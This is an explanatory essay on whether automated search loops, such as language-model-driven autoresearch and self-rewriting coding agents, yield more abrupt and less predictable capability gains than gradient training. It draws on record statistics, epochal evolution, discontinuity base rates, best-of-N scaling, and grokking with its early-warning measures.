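# Do search-based outer loops produce more discontinuous capability jumps than gradient training?

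## What is an outer loop, and what counts as a jump?

Gradient training and search are two ways of improving an AI system automatically. In gradient training, a program computes how to change the system slightly to reduce its error, then makes that change. In search, a program proposes variants, tests them and builds on the ones that score best. Neural networks, including the large language models behind today's chatbots, learn mostly by gradient training. Researchers now also use search to improve the code, training recipes and tools around those networks, often with a language model writing the variants. If search produces new capabilities in larger jumps than gradient training does, or at less predictable times, developers and governments will find it harder to prepare for them. Comparing the two methods takes care because people usually use them together and tend to plot their results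 on different kinds of graph.

Suppose we use gradient training to teach a model to output 6 when given 2. The model multiplies its input by one adjustable number, a weight *w*, so the right value of *w* is 3. Its error is the squared gap between its output and 6, or (2*w* − 6)². At *w* = 1, the error is 16 and its slope is −16, so raising *w* lowers the error. Each training step moves *w* against the slope by a small fraction of it, here one twentieth. The first step takes *w* to 1.8 and the error to 5.76, and the next two bring the error to 2.07 and 0.75. Training a real network adjusts billions of weights at once in this way.

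Search on the same problem tries changes and keeps those that lower the error, without computing a slope. It might try *w* = 0.4, find an error of 27 and discard the change, then try 1.3 (error 11.6, keep), 0.9 (error 17.6, discard) and 2.7 (error 0.36, keep). On a problem this simple, search is a clumsy substitute for following the slope. But it needs only a score, so it also works on things that have no slope, such as a computer program, where "slightly more of this line of code" has no meaning.

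### Loops inside loops

A search-based outer loop can have gradient training inside it. One example is autoresearch, a system by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that attracted wide attention in March 2026. In *Bilevel Autoresearch*, Qu and Lu (2026) describe how the system's cycle runs in their experiments. A language model proposes a change to the settings of a small network's training script. The script then trains the network by gradients for 300 seconds. If the trained network predicts unseen text better than the best one so far, the system keeps the change. Otherwise, it discards the change.

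The gradient training is the inner loop here and the keep-or-discard cycle is the outer loop. More generally, an outer loop is the process that changes a learning system's design, code, training recipe or goals between rounds of learning or testing, and the inner loop is the learning or problem-solving within one round. Mathematicians call the nested problem bilevel optimization and write it as

$$\min_{\phi} F(\phi, \theta^*(\phi)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(\phi) \in \arg\min_{\theta} f(\theta, \phi)$$

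Here θ is what the inner loop adjusts (such as the weights) and φ is what the outer loop adjusts (the recipe). For each recipe φ, the inner loop finds the weights that minimize its error *f*, and the outer loop searches for the recipe whose resulting weights do best on the outer score *F*. Practical systems only approximate this because they stop after a fixed number of trials.

"Inner" and "outer" are relative terms. Qu and Lu call the keep-or-discard cycle the inner loop because they put another loop around it that rewrites its search code. Steven Byrnes, by contrast, calls gradient descent the outer algorithm in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, because it edits the trained model inside it. The essayist Gwern applies the same distinction beyond computing in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. He describes a slow outer process, such as bankruptcy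 or death, that constrains a fast inner process that can go wrong. The outer process uses data inefficiently but is tied to real results.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear example of search inside search, built by the AI company Weco. A research agent (a language model plus the code that steers it) edits programs for engineering tasks until a fixed budget runs out. A second agent rewrites the first agent's code, and the system keeps a rewrite only if it scores higher on data hidden from the agent under test. Neither loop changes the language models' weights, but on some tasks the programs train networks with gradients, which adds a third level.

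Frontier AI development already combines gradient training with search. Developers train the models by gradients, but they choose the architecture, data mixture and training schedule by running experiments and keeping what works, which is an outer loop. AI agents are taking over part of this search. According to *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026), Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%. Karpathy predicted that "All LLM frontier labs will do this". In *A-Evolve-Training* (2026), the outer loop edits the code and data used to train a 30-billion-parameter model, and each trial is a complete run of post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on text. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) reports that agents improved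 three starting recipes without human intervention during the search.

How much an outer loop can do depends on what it may edit. Byrnes separates outer loops that tune a few settings of a human design from those that do the main design work, and doubts that the second kind will produce human-level AI. Byrnes argues that learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run, so searching over them takes even more, and that they are simple enough in principle for people to invent. At the time, people had invented every well-known learning algorithm. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) now provides at least one strong exception, a learning rule discovered by machine, although the outer loop that found it used gradients. The 2026 systems that rewrite training code fall somewhere between Byrnes's two kinds.

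### Four horizontal axes

Progress can look smooth when plotted against one quantity and abrupt against another. Graphs commonly plot a score against one of four quantities: training steps (successive updates to one network's weights), model scale (which compares finished models of different sizes), the number of candidates a search has tested, or calendar time. Outsiders mostly see progress against calendar time.

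In Qu and Lu's experiments, a single candidate contains a whole 300-second training run. A search curve with a point for every candidate will look more jagged than a training curve with a point for every step, partly because each point on the search curve covers an entire training run. Quintin Pope gives an extreme example in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. At two updates a second for 20 years, one human brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates within a single generation, so a change that looks sudden when measured in generations can be very slow when measured in learning steps.

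How sudden progress looks also depends on whether it is plotted against candidates tested or calendar time. The main run by Srikanth and colleagues tested 99 rewrites and accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, which raised the best grade from 0.703 to 0.778. The whole run took eight days, so anyone testing the company's agent once a month would have seen a single increase.

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, shows the same problem with scale. It had 175 billion parameters, while the largest earlier language model, only a few months older, had 17 billion. Readers of Nuño Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* disagreed about whether this was a jump. One called it close to a textbook case of continuous progress, since the model's skill at predicting text followed a known law relating performance to size. Another replied that the test should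 be how far and how quickly GPT-3 beat the best previous result. Both can be right, because progress over time depends on how performance varies with scale and on how fast developers add scale. If a developer suddenly spends ten times as much, performance can improve abruptly over time while still following a smooth law of scale.

### Measuring a jump

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, measures the size of a jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate arrive at once (*Discontinuous progress investigation*, 2015, last substantially updated in 2020). For example, a metric that has been rising 2 points a year and then gains 20 points in one step has made a ten-year jump.

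The full calculation also subtracts the time that has passed since the previous data point. If a metric stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by two a year and now reaches 800, the gain is worth 100 years of progress, and the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that if nothing happens for a century and then a century's expected progress comes all at once, that is not a discontinuity. This matters for search because its scores often plateau. A step that only brings the score back up to its long-run trend is not a jump, however steep it looks. The same arithmetic applies to the other axes. If a search has been gaining one point per ten candidates and then gains five points on the next candidate, the jump is 49 candidates.

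The method's weak point is that someone has to decide what the previous trend was. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead on a hyperbolic curve, which fits the same history of warships better. AI Impacts therefore also asks a researcher to judge whether each jump departs clearly from an established trend, and calls those that do "robust". It calls a jump of at least ten years moderate and one of at least a hundred years large. The method doesn't cover first appearances, because any rise from zero would count as infinitely many years of progress.

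Using this definition, AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found at least one large and robust discontinuity in 12 of them, or 32%. Ten events produced these discontinuities, including the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph. Many of the trends run for centuries, so the annual rate is far lower, about one in a thousand for the average trend. Chess programs' ratings showed no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018, and neither did image recognition when AlexNet, the network that started the deep-learning boom, won its contest in 2012. However, ten years is a very coarse threshold for AI. A five-year jump in a current AI metric would startle people in the field but would not meet it.

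AI Impacts stresses that these figures do not come from a fair sample of technology. Its researchers looked for abrupt cases, collecting around ninety suggestions from friends, questions on Facebook and Quora, image searches for steep graphs, and a bounty. The bounty offered $50 to $500 per strong example, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*. The researchers followed no formal procedure in choosing among the suggestions. The 32% is therefore a loose upper bound for technologies of a similar kind.

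Sempere tried to correct for this by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably had no interest in discontinuities. Twelve seemed to have had a big discontinuity. Sempere guessed that closer study would confirm a third of those, which gives four in 50, and rounded this to a prior of about 10%. The sample is better, but the measurement is worse because the judgments came mostly from reading encyclopedia entries. A reply from the AI Impacts side suggested that the true rate could be lower still, because a broad category such as robotics contains many technologies and counts as discontinuous if any one of them jumps.

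In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts calls the base rate of discontinuous progress "extremely low". It finds none of the arguments for treating advanced AI as an exception convincing, including one based on the rapid rise of humans over other hominids. This base rate deserves some weight as a starting point for outer loops, since human engineering also works by proposing and testing. But it describes the work of whole industries over calendar time, so it cannot settle what happens from one candidate to the next inside an automated search.

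### Size and timing

The size of a jump is separate from its predictability. A search could gain 20 points on every hundredth candidate and none in between, whatever the seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices). It would make large jumps, but it would reach 60 points at candidate 300 every time. Another search could gain one point at a time, at random intervals that average two candidates under some seeds and twelve under others. It would reach 60 points after about 120 candidates in a lucky run and about 720 in an unlucky one.

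The first search makes steps twenty times as large as the second's, but anyone who has watched it once can predict when the next step will come. With the second, people can see well in advance that it is getting closer to 60 points, but they can't predict well when it will get there. In practice, large steps and uncertain timing probably tend to go together, because luck averages out over many small independent gains but not when a capability depends on one rare find. This is only a tendency, so evidence of large steps isn't necessarily evidence of uncertain timing, or vice versa.

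The repeated runs available so far mostly help us judge how uncertain the results are. Srikanth and colleagues ran their procedure two more times, and those runs accepted two and four rewrites, compared with seven in the original run. In Qu and Lu's three repeats, the network's prediction error fell by 0.065, 0.011 and 0.058 bits per byte of text with the extra outer loop, and by 0.009, 0.008 and 0.011 with only the basic cycle. The extra loop helped on average, but its results varied much more between runs. Three repeats is very few, and randomness in training alone made the starting error vary by 0.020 between repeats, which is more than the basic cycle's whole gain.

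### The best candidate and the average one

The usual graph of a search shows the highest score found up to each point. This best-so-far curve can rise or stay flat but never fall, so it looks like a staircase even when the candidates as a group are improving at a steady rate. In the invented search below, each round tests a batch of candidates.

| Round | Average score | Best in the round | Best so far |
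|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 58 | 58 |
| 2 | 51 | 56 | 58 |
| 3 | 52 | 57 | 58 |
| 4 | 53 | 63 | 63 |
| 5 | 54 | 60 | 63 |
| 6 | 55 | 62 | 63 |

The average rises by exactly one point each round. The best-so-far curve stays flat for three rounds, rises five points in one round and then stays flat again, because a new record requires an unusually good candidate and those appear irregularly. Noise in the scoring adds to the effect, since a candidate can also set a record by luck, and later candidates then have to beat that inflated score.

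*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) plots both the best agent's score and the average score of all agents. In the experiment, a coding agent rewrote its own code for 80 iterations, which raised its best score on a set of real software problems from 20% to 50%. The average can hide a large improvement in a single agent. If one agent in a hundred improves by 30 points, the average rises by only 0.3 points. Users do experience the jumps in the best score, because developers release their best candidate.

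It is misleading to compare a search's best-so-far curve with an ordinary training curve, which shows the network's current error at each step, including the bad steps. The search will look jumpy and the training smooth, and some of that difference would remain even if both processes improved in exactly the same way.

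## Why does search advance in steps?

The simplest search is blind sampling, which draws every candidate at random from the same distribution, regardless of earlier results, and keeps the best one so far. Real searches do better, but blind sampling is a useful baseline because it can be analyzed exactly. Even here, progress comes in steps, because the best score stays flat until a new candidate beats it.

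Call a candidate that beats every earlier one a record. If there are no ties, the chance that trial *n* sets a record is 1/*n*, because the best of the first *n* candidates is equally likely to be any of them, including the last. The expected number of records in *n* trials is therefore

$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n} \approx \ln n + 0.577$$

This comes to about 5.2 records for 100 trials and 7.5 for 1,000, so the last 900 trials add only 2.3 records. The count also varies by chance. The variance formula in Krug's *Records in a changing world* implies a standard deviation of 1.9 records after 100 trials, so three or seven records would not be unusual.

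The waits between records vary far more. Suppose trial *n* has just set a record. The next record comes later than trial *m* only if the best of the first *m* candidates is among the first *n*, which has probability *n*/*m*. After a record at trial 100, the median next record is at trial 200, but one time in ten it comes later than trial 1,000, and one time in a hundred later than trial 10,000. These long waits are common enough to make the average wait infinite. It is much easier to estimate when the previous record occurred. Krug writes that records can be "predicted only with hindsight", since the record before a late one came, on average, about halfway through the search up to that point.

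None of this depends on how the scores are distributed, so the theory applies to anything that behaves like repeated independent draws. Redner and Petersen's *On the Role of Global Warming on the Statistics of Record-Breaking Temperatures* tests it against 126 years of daily temperatures in Philadelphia, treating each calendar day as its own sequence with one draw a year. The theory predicts about 365/*t* record highs in year *t*, falling to about three a year by the end of the data. The actual counts fluctuated from year to year but followed that trend.

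### How large is each gain?

The size of each gain does depend on the distribution, specifically on its upper tail, which determines how rare very good candidates are. Sabhapandit (2019), in *Extremes and Records*, derives how the best of *N* draws grows for several kinds of tail. Redner and Petersen calculate the typical size of successive records for Gaussian and exponential distributions, and the same calculation gives the last row below.

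| Upper tail of the scores | Best of *N* draws grows roughly as | Typical successive gains |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (thin) | √(2 ln *N*) | 0.80, 0.57, 0.46, then 0.39 standard deviations |
| Exponential | ln *N* | The same amount every time |
| Power law, where the share of candidates above *x* falls as 1/*x*² (heavy) | √*N* | Each record is about twice the last |

Two blind searches could therefore set records on the same trials while one improved in small steps and the other in large ones. A heavy tail also makes the level reached less predictable. With Gaussian scores, the best of *N* varies less between runs as *N* grows, whereas with power-law scores the variation grows as fast as the best score. Heavy tails are impossible near the top of a test capped at 100%, so I expect the doubling pattern mainly in open-ended measures, such as how many times faster a program runs.

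Blind sampling is still in everyday use. In best-of-*N* sampling, a language model answers the same question *N* times and a scoring model picks the answer it rates highest. If the scorer were perfect, more samples could only help. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show what changes when it isn't. Suppose that correct answers get higher scores on average but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. With few samples, the higher average wins. With many samples, the top score increasingly belongs to a wrong answer. For Gaussian scores, the crossover comes at roughly

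$$n^\star = e^{(d/s)^2/2}$$

where *d* is the gap between the average scores of correct and wrong answers, and *s* is the gap between their standard deviations. If *d* is 1 and *s* is 0.3, that is about 260 samples. Beyond this point, the best-so-far score keeps rising while the selected answers tend to get worse, so some of the steps on such a curve aren't improvements at all.

### When the candidates improve

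If a search samples blindly, new records should soon become rare. Erdil and Sevilla (2023) explain why with an example in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*. If the current record is at the top 10% mark of the distribution, beating it takes ten draws on average. The new record will be somewhere around the top 5% mark, so beating that one takes about twenty. Over a long run, the number of draws between records grows by a factor of about 2.7 with each record.

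Erdil and Sevilla tested a model of blind sampling against 1,731 world records in speedrunning, where people compete to finish video games quickly, and 1,552 improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks. The calendar time between improvements stayed constant or lengthened slowly, which rules out blind sampling at a constant rate. The model could still fit if people made exponentially more attempts over time. Erdil and Sevilla object that anyone free to choose both the attempt rate and the tail of the distribution of results can fit any series of steps, so the model no longer explains much.

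A more natural explanation is that the candidates get better. Krug describes a result for scores that drift upward by a fixed amount *c* per trial. The chance of a record settles at a constant instead of falling as 1/*n*, as it does in blind sampling. For one convenient distribution with spread parameter *b*, that constant is 1 − e^(−*c*/*b*). A drift of a tenth of *b* per trial therefore gives a record about every ten trials for as long as the drift lasts, while the chance of a record at trial 1,000 of blind sampling is one in a thousand.

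Most practical searches create this kind of drift because they build on their winners. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that when language models write the variants, the strongest models make frequent small gains. Steady drift can still include large steps. In the model that Erdil and Sevilla fitted to the benchmarks, about one improvement in fifty is ten times as large as the recent ones. Those benchmarks record the work of a whole research community, so this result is better evidence about human trial and error than about an automated loop.

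### Plateaus without standing still

Building on winners can also produce long plateaus if many different candidates have the same score. In *The Evolutionary Unfolding of Complexity*, Crutchfield and van Nimwegen (1999) use the term "epochal evolution" for the resulting pattern, in which the score stays steady for long periods and then rises suddenly.

In their example, the search evolves strings of 30 bits. Each string is a genotype, the full description of a candidate. It is divided into three blocks of ten bits, and its score is the number of blocks that are entirely correct, so a block with nine correct bits earns nothing. Researchers call this a Royal Road function. Of the roughly 1.07 billion possible strings, one scores three, 3,069 score two, about 3.14 million score one, and the rest score zero.

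In each generation, the program copies 250 strings, favoring those with higher scores, and flips each bit with probability 0.005. In the run shown, the first complete block appeared around generation 20, the second around generation 60 and the third around generation 170. Each time, copies of the better string spread through the population within tens of generations at most, and then the average score leveled off again.

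The strings keep changing throughout a plateau. Once two blocks are complete, the ten bits of the third can take any of 1,023 incomplete settings without affecting the score. Selection removes strings that damage a finished block but doesn't favor any of the others, so the population drifts among them. Eventually a mutation completes the third block through what Crutchfield and van Nimwegen call a portal, a connection to a higher-scoring set of strings. Someone watching only the score would have no warning of this mutation.

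The height of each plateau is easier to predict than its length. The average score on a plateau is close to the best score multiplied by the chance that a copy leaves all the finished bits intact. With two finished blocks, this gives 2 × 0.995²⁰, or about 1.8. The theory assumes that the population spreads evenly over equally good strings, but members of the population are close relatives, so this isn't quite true. Crutchfield and van Nimwegen report that this error hardly affects the predicted heights but can significantly affect the waiting times.

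The steps also depend on population size. If the population had more strings than there are possible genotypes, here over a billion, it would almost certainly contain the best string from the start. The average score would then rise smoothly over a few generations as copies of that string spread, with no plateaus. A population this large smooths the curve plotted against generations, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed, since the first generation alone would use over a billion evaluations.

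### Drifting around a barrier or crossing it

A search can also stall because every small change makes things worse. Biologists picture a population stuck on a low hill, separated from a higher hill by a valley, or fitness barrier. On a Royal Road plateau, however, a level path leads to the portal, and the only difficulty is finding it. *Metastable Evolutionary Dynamics* (van Nimwegen and Crutchfield, 1999) calls this an entropy barrier and compares how long populations take to get past each kind. Drifting along the level path is orders of magnitude faster than crossing the valley.

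Researchers have found that the width of a fitness barrier, the number of mutations needed to cross it, matters much more than its depth, the loss of score along the way. The waiting time grows roughly exponentially with width. By contrast, the time a particle takes to escape a well grows exponentially with the height of the wall. Only one line of mutants has to cross a fitness barrier, not the whole population, but that line must collect all the necessary changes before it dies out. At a mutation rate of 0.005, each additional bit that must mutate makes a direct crossing in a single copy about 200 times rarer.

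A loop like autoresearch keeps a change only if the score improves. Applied strictly, that rule rejects both the harmful steps needed to cross a valley and the neutral steps needed to drift around it. An improvement that requires three changes, none of which helps alone, then has to arrive in a single proposal. Noise in the scores eases this constraint a little, because some neutral changes score better by chance and are kept. A proposer that can make several coordinated edits at once eases it more, because the valley's width is the number of proposals needed to cross it, however many lines of code each one changes.

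### How uncertain is the wait?

Suppose a plateau ends when a random trial gets all ten bits of a block right, which has probability 1/1,024. The average wait is 1,024 trials and the median is about 710, but the 5th and 95th percentiles are about 53 and 3,070, a factor of nearly 60 apart. Past failures don't help predict when the plateau will end, since the expected remaining wait after 1,000 failures is still 1,024 trials.

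Now suppose that progress requires 100 such stages in sequence, with independent waits. The average total is 102,400 trials. For a single stage, the standard deviation is about as large as the mean. Because the variances of independent waits add, the standard deviation grows by a factor of √100 = 10 over the 100 stages, while the mean grows by a factor of 100. The relative uncertainty therefore falls to about 10%, and nine runs in ten finish between roughly 86,000 and 120,000 trials. Someone could forecast the end of this search quite well without being able to predict when the next step would come.

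This averaging works only if no stage dominates. For independent stages with average waits *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on, the relative uncertainty is approximately

$$\frac{\sqrt{m_1^2 + m_2^2 + \dots}}{m_1 + m_2 + \dots}$$

If one hard stage takes up half of the expected time, the uncertainty stays at about 50% or more, no matter how many easy stages surround it.

*Optimizing Epochal Evolutionary Search* (van Nimwegen and Crutchfield, 1998) provides data to check this. The paper reports runs that evolved strings under a Royal Staircase function, a relative of the Royal Road. In this function, a block counts only if all the blocks to its left are complete, so the stages have to come in order. The table compares the measured variation in the number of evaluations with the variation that equal, independent stages would give.

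| Blocks | Bits per block | Mean evaluations to finish | Standard deviation | Relative uncertainty | If all stages were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 190,000 | 100,000 | 53% | 50% |
| 6 | 6 | 55,000 | 30,000 | 55% | 41% |
| 8 | 8 | 530,000 | 210,000 | 40% | 35% |
| 10 | 5 | 120,000 | 49,000 | 41% | 32% |

Averaging helps, but less than the ideal calculation suggests, because the stages probably aren't equal. The population often loses a newly found string before it can spread, especially late in a run, and has to find it again. With eight blocks, some runs finished in fewer than 100,000 evaluations while others took more than a million. Even the ideal calculation gives 32% for ten stages, and it gives 10% only if the task breaks into about a hundred comparable pieces.

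### What the scoring function contributes

So far, the large steps have come from scores that reward only complete blocks. Ter-Sarkisov and Marsland (2011) analyzed one such score, Royal Roads, in *Convergence of a Recombination-Based Elitist Evolutionary Algorithm*. Because it doesn't show progress within a block, they tracked that progress with a separate function called OneMax, which counts the correct bits.

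The difference is easy to calculate for a single block. Start with ten bits, five of them wrong. On each trial, flip one bit chosen at random, and keep the result unless the score falls. If every correct bit earns a point, the chance of an improvement is 5/10 at first, then 4/10 and so on down to 1/10. The expected time to finish is the sum of the waits:

$$\frac{10}{5}+\frac{10}{4}+\frac{10}{3}+\frac{10}{2}+\frac{10}{1} \approx 23 \text{ trials}$$

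If only the complete block earns points, the search accepts every flip, including those that undo earlier progress, until it happens to complete the block. From the same starting point, that takes about 1,178 trials on average. The bits, proposals and acceptance rule are the same in both cases, so the change in scoring alone replaces five gains of one point, spread over about 23 trials, with a single gain of ten points after about fifty times as many trials.

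I therefore think the irregular timing comes largely from search itself. Even when every correct bit earns a point, the score rises only when a random flip happens to correct a bit, and the time this takes varies from run to run. The size of the steps and the length of the plateaus depend mostly on the scoring function and on whether proposals can reach a better candidate without passing through worse ones. Search can avoid large jumps if its score rewards partial progress and small changes can raise that score.

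An all-or-nothing score is flat almost everywhere, so gradient training has no useful slope to follow. People who want to use gradients have to choose a score that changes gradually, and they often leave all-or-nothing problems to search. This biases everyday comparisons of the two methods, because some of the jumpiness people see in search comes from the problems they give it.

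## Why does gradient training also stall and then improve suddenly?

Gradient training can stall for most of a run even when the error changes smoothly with the weights. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman et al., 2022) studied this using sparse parity. Each input is a random string of *n* bits, but the label depends on only *k* of them. The label is 1 if an odd number of those *k* bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The network has to find which bits matter, and with *n* = 50 and *k* = 3 there are 19,600 possible subsets.

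In sparse parity, as in a Royal Road block, a nearly correct answer scores no better than a wrong one. If a learner picks two of the three relevant bits and one wrong one, the parity of its choice matches the label exactly half the time, the same as guessing. Networks can still learn the problem. Barak and colleagues tried fifteen network designs on inputs of 10 to 30 bits with two to four relevant bits, and every combination succeeded in at least a fifth of its runs at some learning rate. With almost all the designs, the error barely moved for a long time and then fell quickly.

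### Luck or hidden progress?

One explanation is that training searches more or less at random until it finds the right bits. The other is that every step slightly strengthens the right answer, but the error doesn't noticeably fall until that answer is strong enough to affect the output.

Barak and colleagues ran a million training runs and none succeeded unusually early, although some took much longer than usual. If training were a random search over the 19,600 subsets, about 51 of those runs would have found the right one on the first guess. The finishing time depended mainly on the network's random starting weights. Runs with the same starting weights but different training examples finished at similar times. Making the network wider also helped less and less, whereas a random search with ten times as many parallel guesses should finish about ten times sooner.

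Barak and colleagues also explain where the hidden signal comes from. If each bit is written as +1 or −1, the label is the product of the relevant bits. Consider a single neuron that adds up its inputs with equal weights and outputs the sum if it is positive. The gradient on each weight depends on how well the label multiplied by that weight's bit predicts whether the sum is positive. If two of 51 bits are relevant, then for a relevant bit this product is the other relevant bit, and any single bit has some influence on the sign of the sum. For an irrelevant bit, the product contains three bits and predicts the sign very poorly. The average gradients are about 0.056 and 0.0011, so the first step moves the relevant weights 49 times as far as the others. The gap shrinks as the number of relevant bits, *k*, grows, and detecting it takes roughly *n*^(*k*−1) examples, where *n* is the total number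 of bits.

This signal then feeds on itself. In a simplified network that Barak and colleagues analyze, the gradient on each relevant weight is the product of the other relevant weights. With three equal weights of size *w*, that gives

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = w^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w(t) = \frac{1}{1/w_0 - t}$$

If *w* starts at 0.01, it reaches 0.02 at time 50, 0.1 at time 90 and 1 at time 99. The output depends on the product of the three weights, which at time 90 is only a thousandth of its final size. Barak and colleagues prove that with three or more relevant bits and a long input, this kind of network has an error of at least 49% for nearly all of its training. The calculation involves no randomness after the start, so a long plateau followed by a sudden drop doesn't require luck.

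Each training step during this plateau brings its end closer, whereas a thousand failures in blind search leave the expected remaining wait unchanged. Someone inspecting the weights might therefore be able to predict the improvement. Barak and colleagues found that the largest change in any weight since the start of training reveals progress while the error is flat. The plateau depends on the network as well as the problem. Two of the fifteen designs, both wide networks with polynomial activations, improved steadily from the beginning.

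### Generalizing long after memorizing

In their sparse parity experiments, Barak and colleagues usually gave the network fresh examples at every step. A different kind of delay can appear when a network trains on the same examples repeatedly. In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to fill in tables of arithmetic. Their best-known example is division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around as on a clock with 97 hours. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it can't use the number's digits. The full table has 9,312 entries, and the network trained on half of them.

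The network fitted the training half in under 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of solving the other half until about step 100,000, and didn't reach nearly perfect accuracy there until close to step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues named this pattern grokking. The usual graph has a logarithmic horizontal axis, which makes the rise look sudden, but it may have taken up to nine-tenths of the training steps. The length of the delay is more remarkable than the speed of the improvement.

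The delay is very sensitive to the amount of data. On another task, combining permutations, when the network trained on about 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the training data lengthened the median time to generalize by 40–50%. With plenty of data, accuracy on seen and unseen entries rose more or less together.

### How a general algorithm replaces a memorized table

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. The task was addition modulo 113, with 30% of the 12,769 pairs for training. The network turns each number into an angle on a circle, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. A full turn returns to the start, which takes care of the wrapping. It then scores every possible answer *c* by

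$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

which is highest when *c* is the right answer. With a single frequency *k*, some wrong answers score almost as high. The network therefore uses five frequencies, whose waves all peak together only at the right answer. When Nanda and colleagues removed those five frequencies from the network's output, performance fell to chance. When they removed everything else, it improved slightly.

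Knowing the algorithm let them trace its growth with two measures. Restricted loss is the error when only the five frequencies remain. Excluded loss is the error on the training examples when those frequencies are gone, so it rises as the network comes to rely on the general algorithm. In the main run, these measures divide training into three phases:

| Epochs | What happens inside the network | Error on unseen pairs |
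|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | It memorizes the training pairs without using the five frequencies | High |
| 1,400–9,400 | The general algorithm forms gradually alongside the memorized answers | Still high |
| 9,400–14,000 | The memorized answers fade | Drops suddenly |

Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step, appears to drive the last two phases. It favors the general algorithm because that algorithm fits the training data with smaller weights than memorization needs. The algorithm has already formed by the time the error drops, and the sudden improvement comes as training removes what was interfering with it.

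This account doesn't cover every case. Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalized without weight decay or some other pressure toward simplicity, but Power and colleagues' division network did so with no weight decay. In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, Leon (2026) reviews a range of explanations, including slow drift toward smaller weights and late learning of useful features, and concludes that nobody has yet unified them. The delay can also be avoided. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attribute it to a mismatch between how training error and test error vary with the size of the weights. They used this idea to induce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, 2023) also found grokking in linear regression and Gaussian processes.

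### Measures that need hindsight

Restricted loss improves thousands of epochs before the visible jump, but a person watching the run for the first time couldn't have calculated this measure, because it requires knowing which five frequencies the network ends up using. Nanda and colleagues identified those frequencies in the finished network and then went back to the earlier checkpoints. They also say they have no general way to predict when the jump will happen. Without a known threshold, a falling curve shows only that something is developing.

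Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, tested whether measures of this kind give advance notice of the jump on another task. Their network was trained to classify pairs of numbers from 0 to 47 by whether the two have the same parity (both even or both odd). Since the rule is known, they could calculate a version of restricted loss directly. In four runs with plateaus of at least 5,000 epochs, this loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before the error on unseen examples did. Measures modeled on those of Barak and colleagues did no better. Total weight movement leveled off early, and the relevant internal feature strengthened only around the time of the jump.

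Lin and Wang found an earlier change by disturbing the training. They raised or lowered the weight decay for 500 epochs, restored it, and recorded when the network generalized. Early in the plateau, the effects followed no stable order. Later, more weight decay consistently brought generalization forward and less delayed it, and larger changes had larger effects. This order appeared roughly 4,000 epochs before the undisturbed network reached 90% accuracy, so the network was changing in an important way while the standard measures showed little. But the test can't warn of the jump in advance, because each measurement requires training the disturbed copies until they generalize. A complete scan of one run used 3,310 copies.

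The same experiments show how uncertain the arrival of a capability can be under gradient training. Lin and Wang started 1,000 runs of the even-or-odd task with the same data and settings but different random seeds. Only 177 reached 95% accuracy on unseen examples within 10,000 epochs, so most runs failed to generalize in that time. Of the 177, 105 had the long plateau and sharp rise that the study required, and the detailed analysis used 30 of those. Its findings about warning signs therefore come from a selected group of runs.

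### Alarms that work during a run

An alarm that doesn't require knowing the final algorithm would be more useful. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, proposes one based on a measure called the commutator defect. Xu updates one copy of the network on a batch of training examples A and then a batch B, updates another copy on B and then A, and measures how far apart their weights end up relative to the size of the updates. The order wouldn't matter if the gradient were the same everywhere nearby, so a large difference means the gradient changes quickly as the weights change. The alarm goes off when the measure exceeds both ten times its early value and a fixed minimum.

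Xu tested the alarm on two tasks. In SCAN, the network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and in Dyck it tracks how deeply brackets are nested. The alarm went off before generalization in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that generalized and in at least 14 of the 15 Dyck runs that did. The table gives the steps for some of these runs, with the three runs in the same order in both columns.

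| Task and learning rate | Alarm | Generalization |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck, 0.001 | 200; 200; 200 | 2,900; 4,400; 7,500 |
| Dyck, 0.0001 | 13,500; 1,000; 9,000 | 29,000; 44,000; 32,000 |
| SCAN, 0.0005 | 1,000; 1,500; 1,500 | 1,800; 16,000; 4,000 |
| SCAN, 0.0001 | 700; 1,700; 1,000 | 6,500; 7,000; 7,200 |

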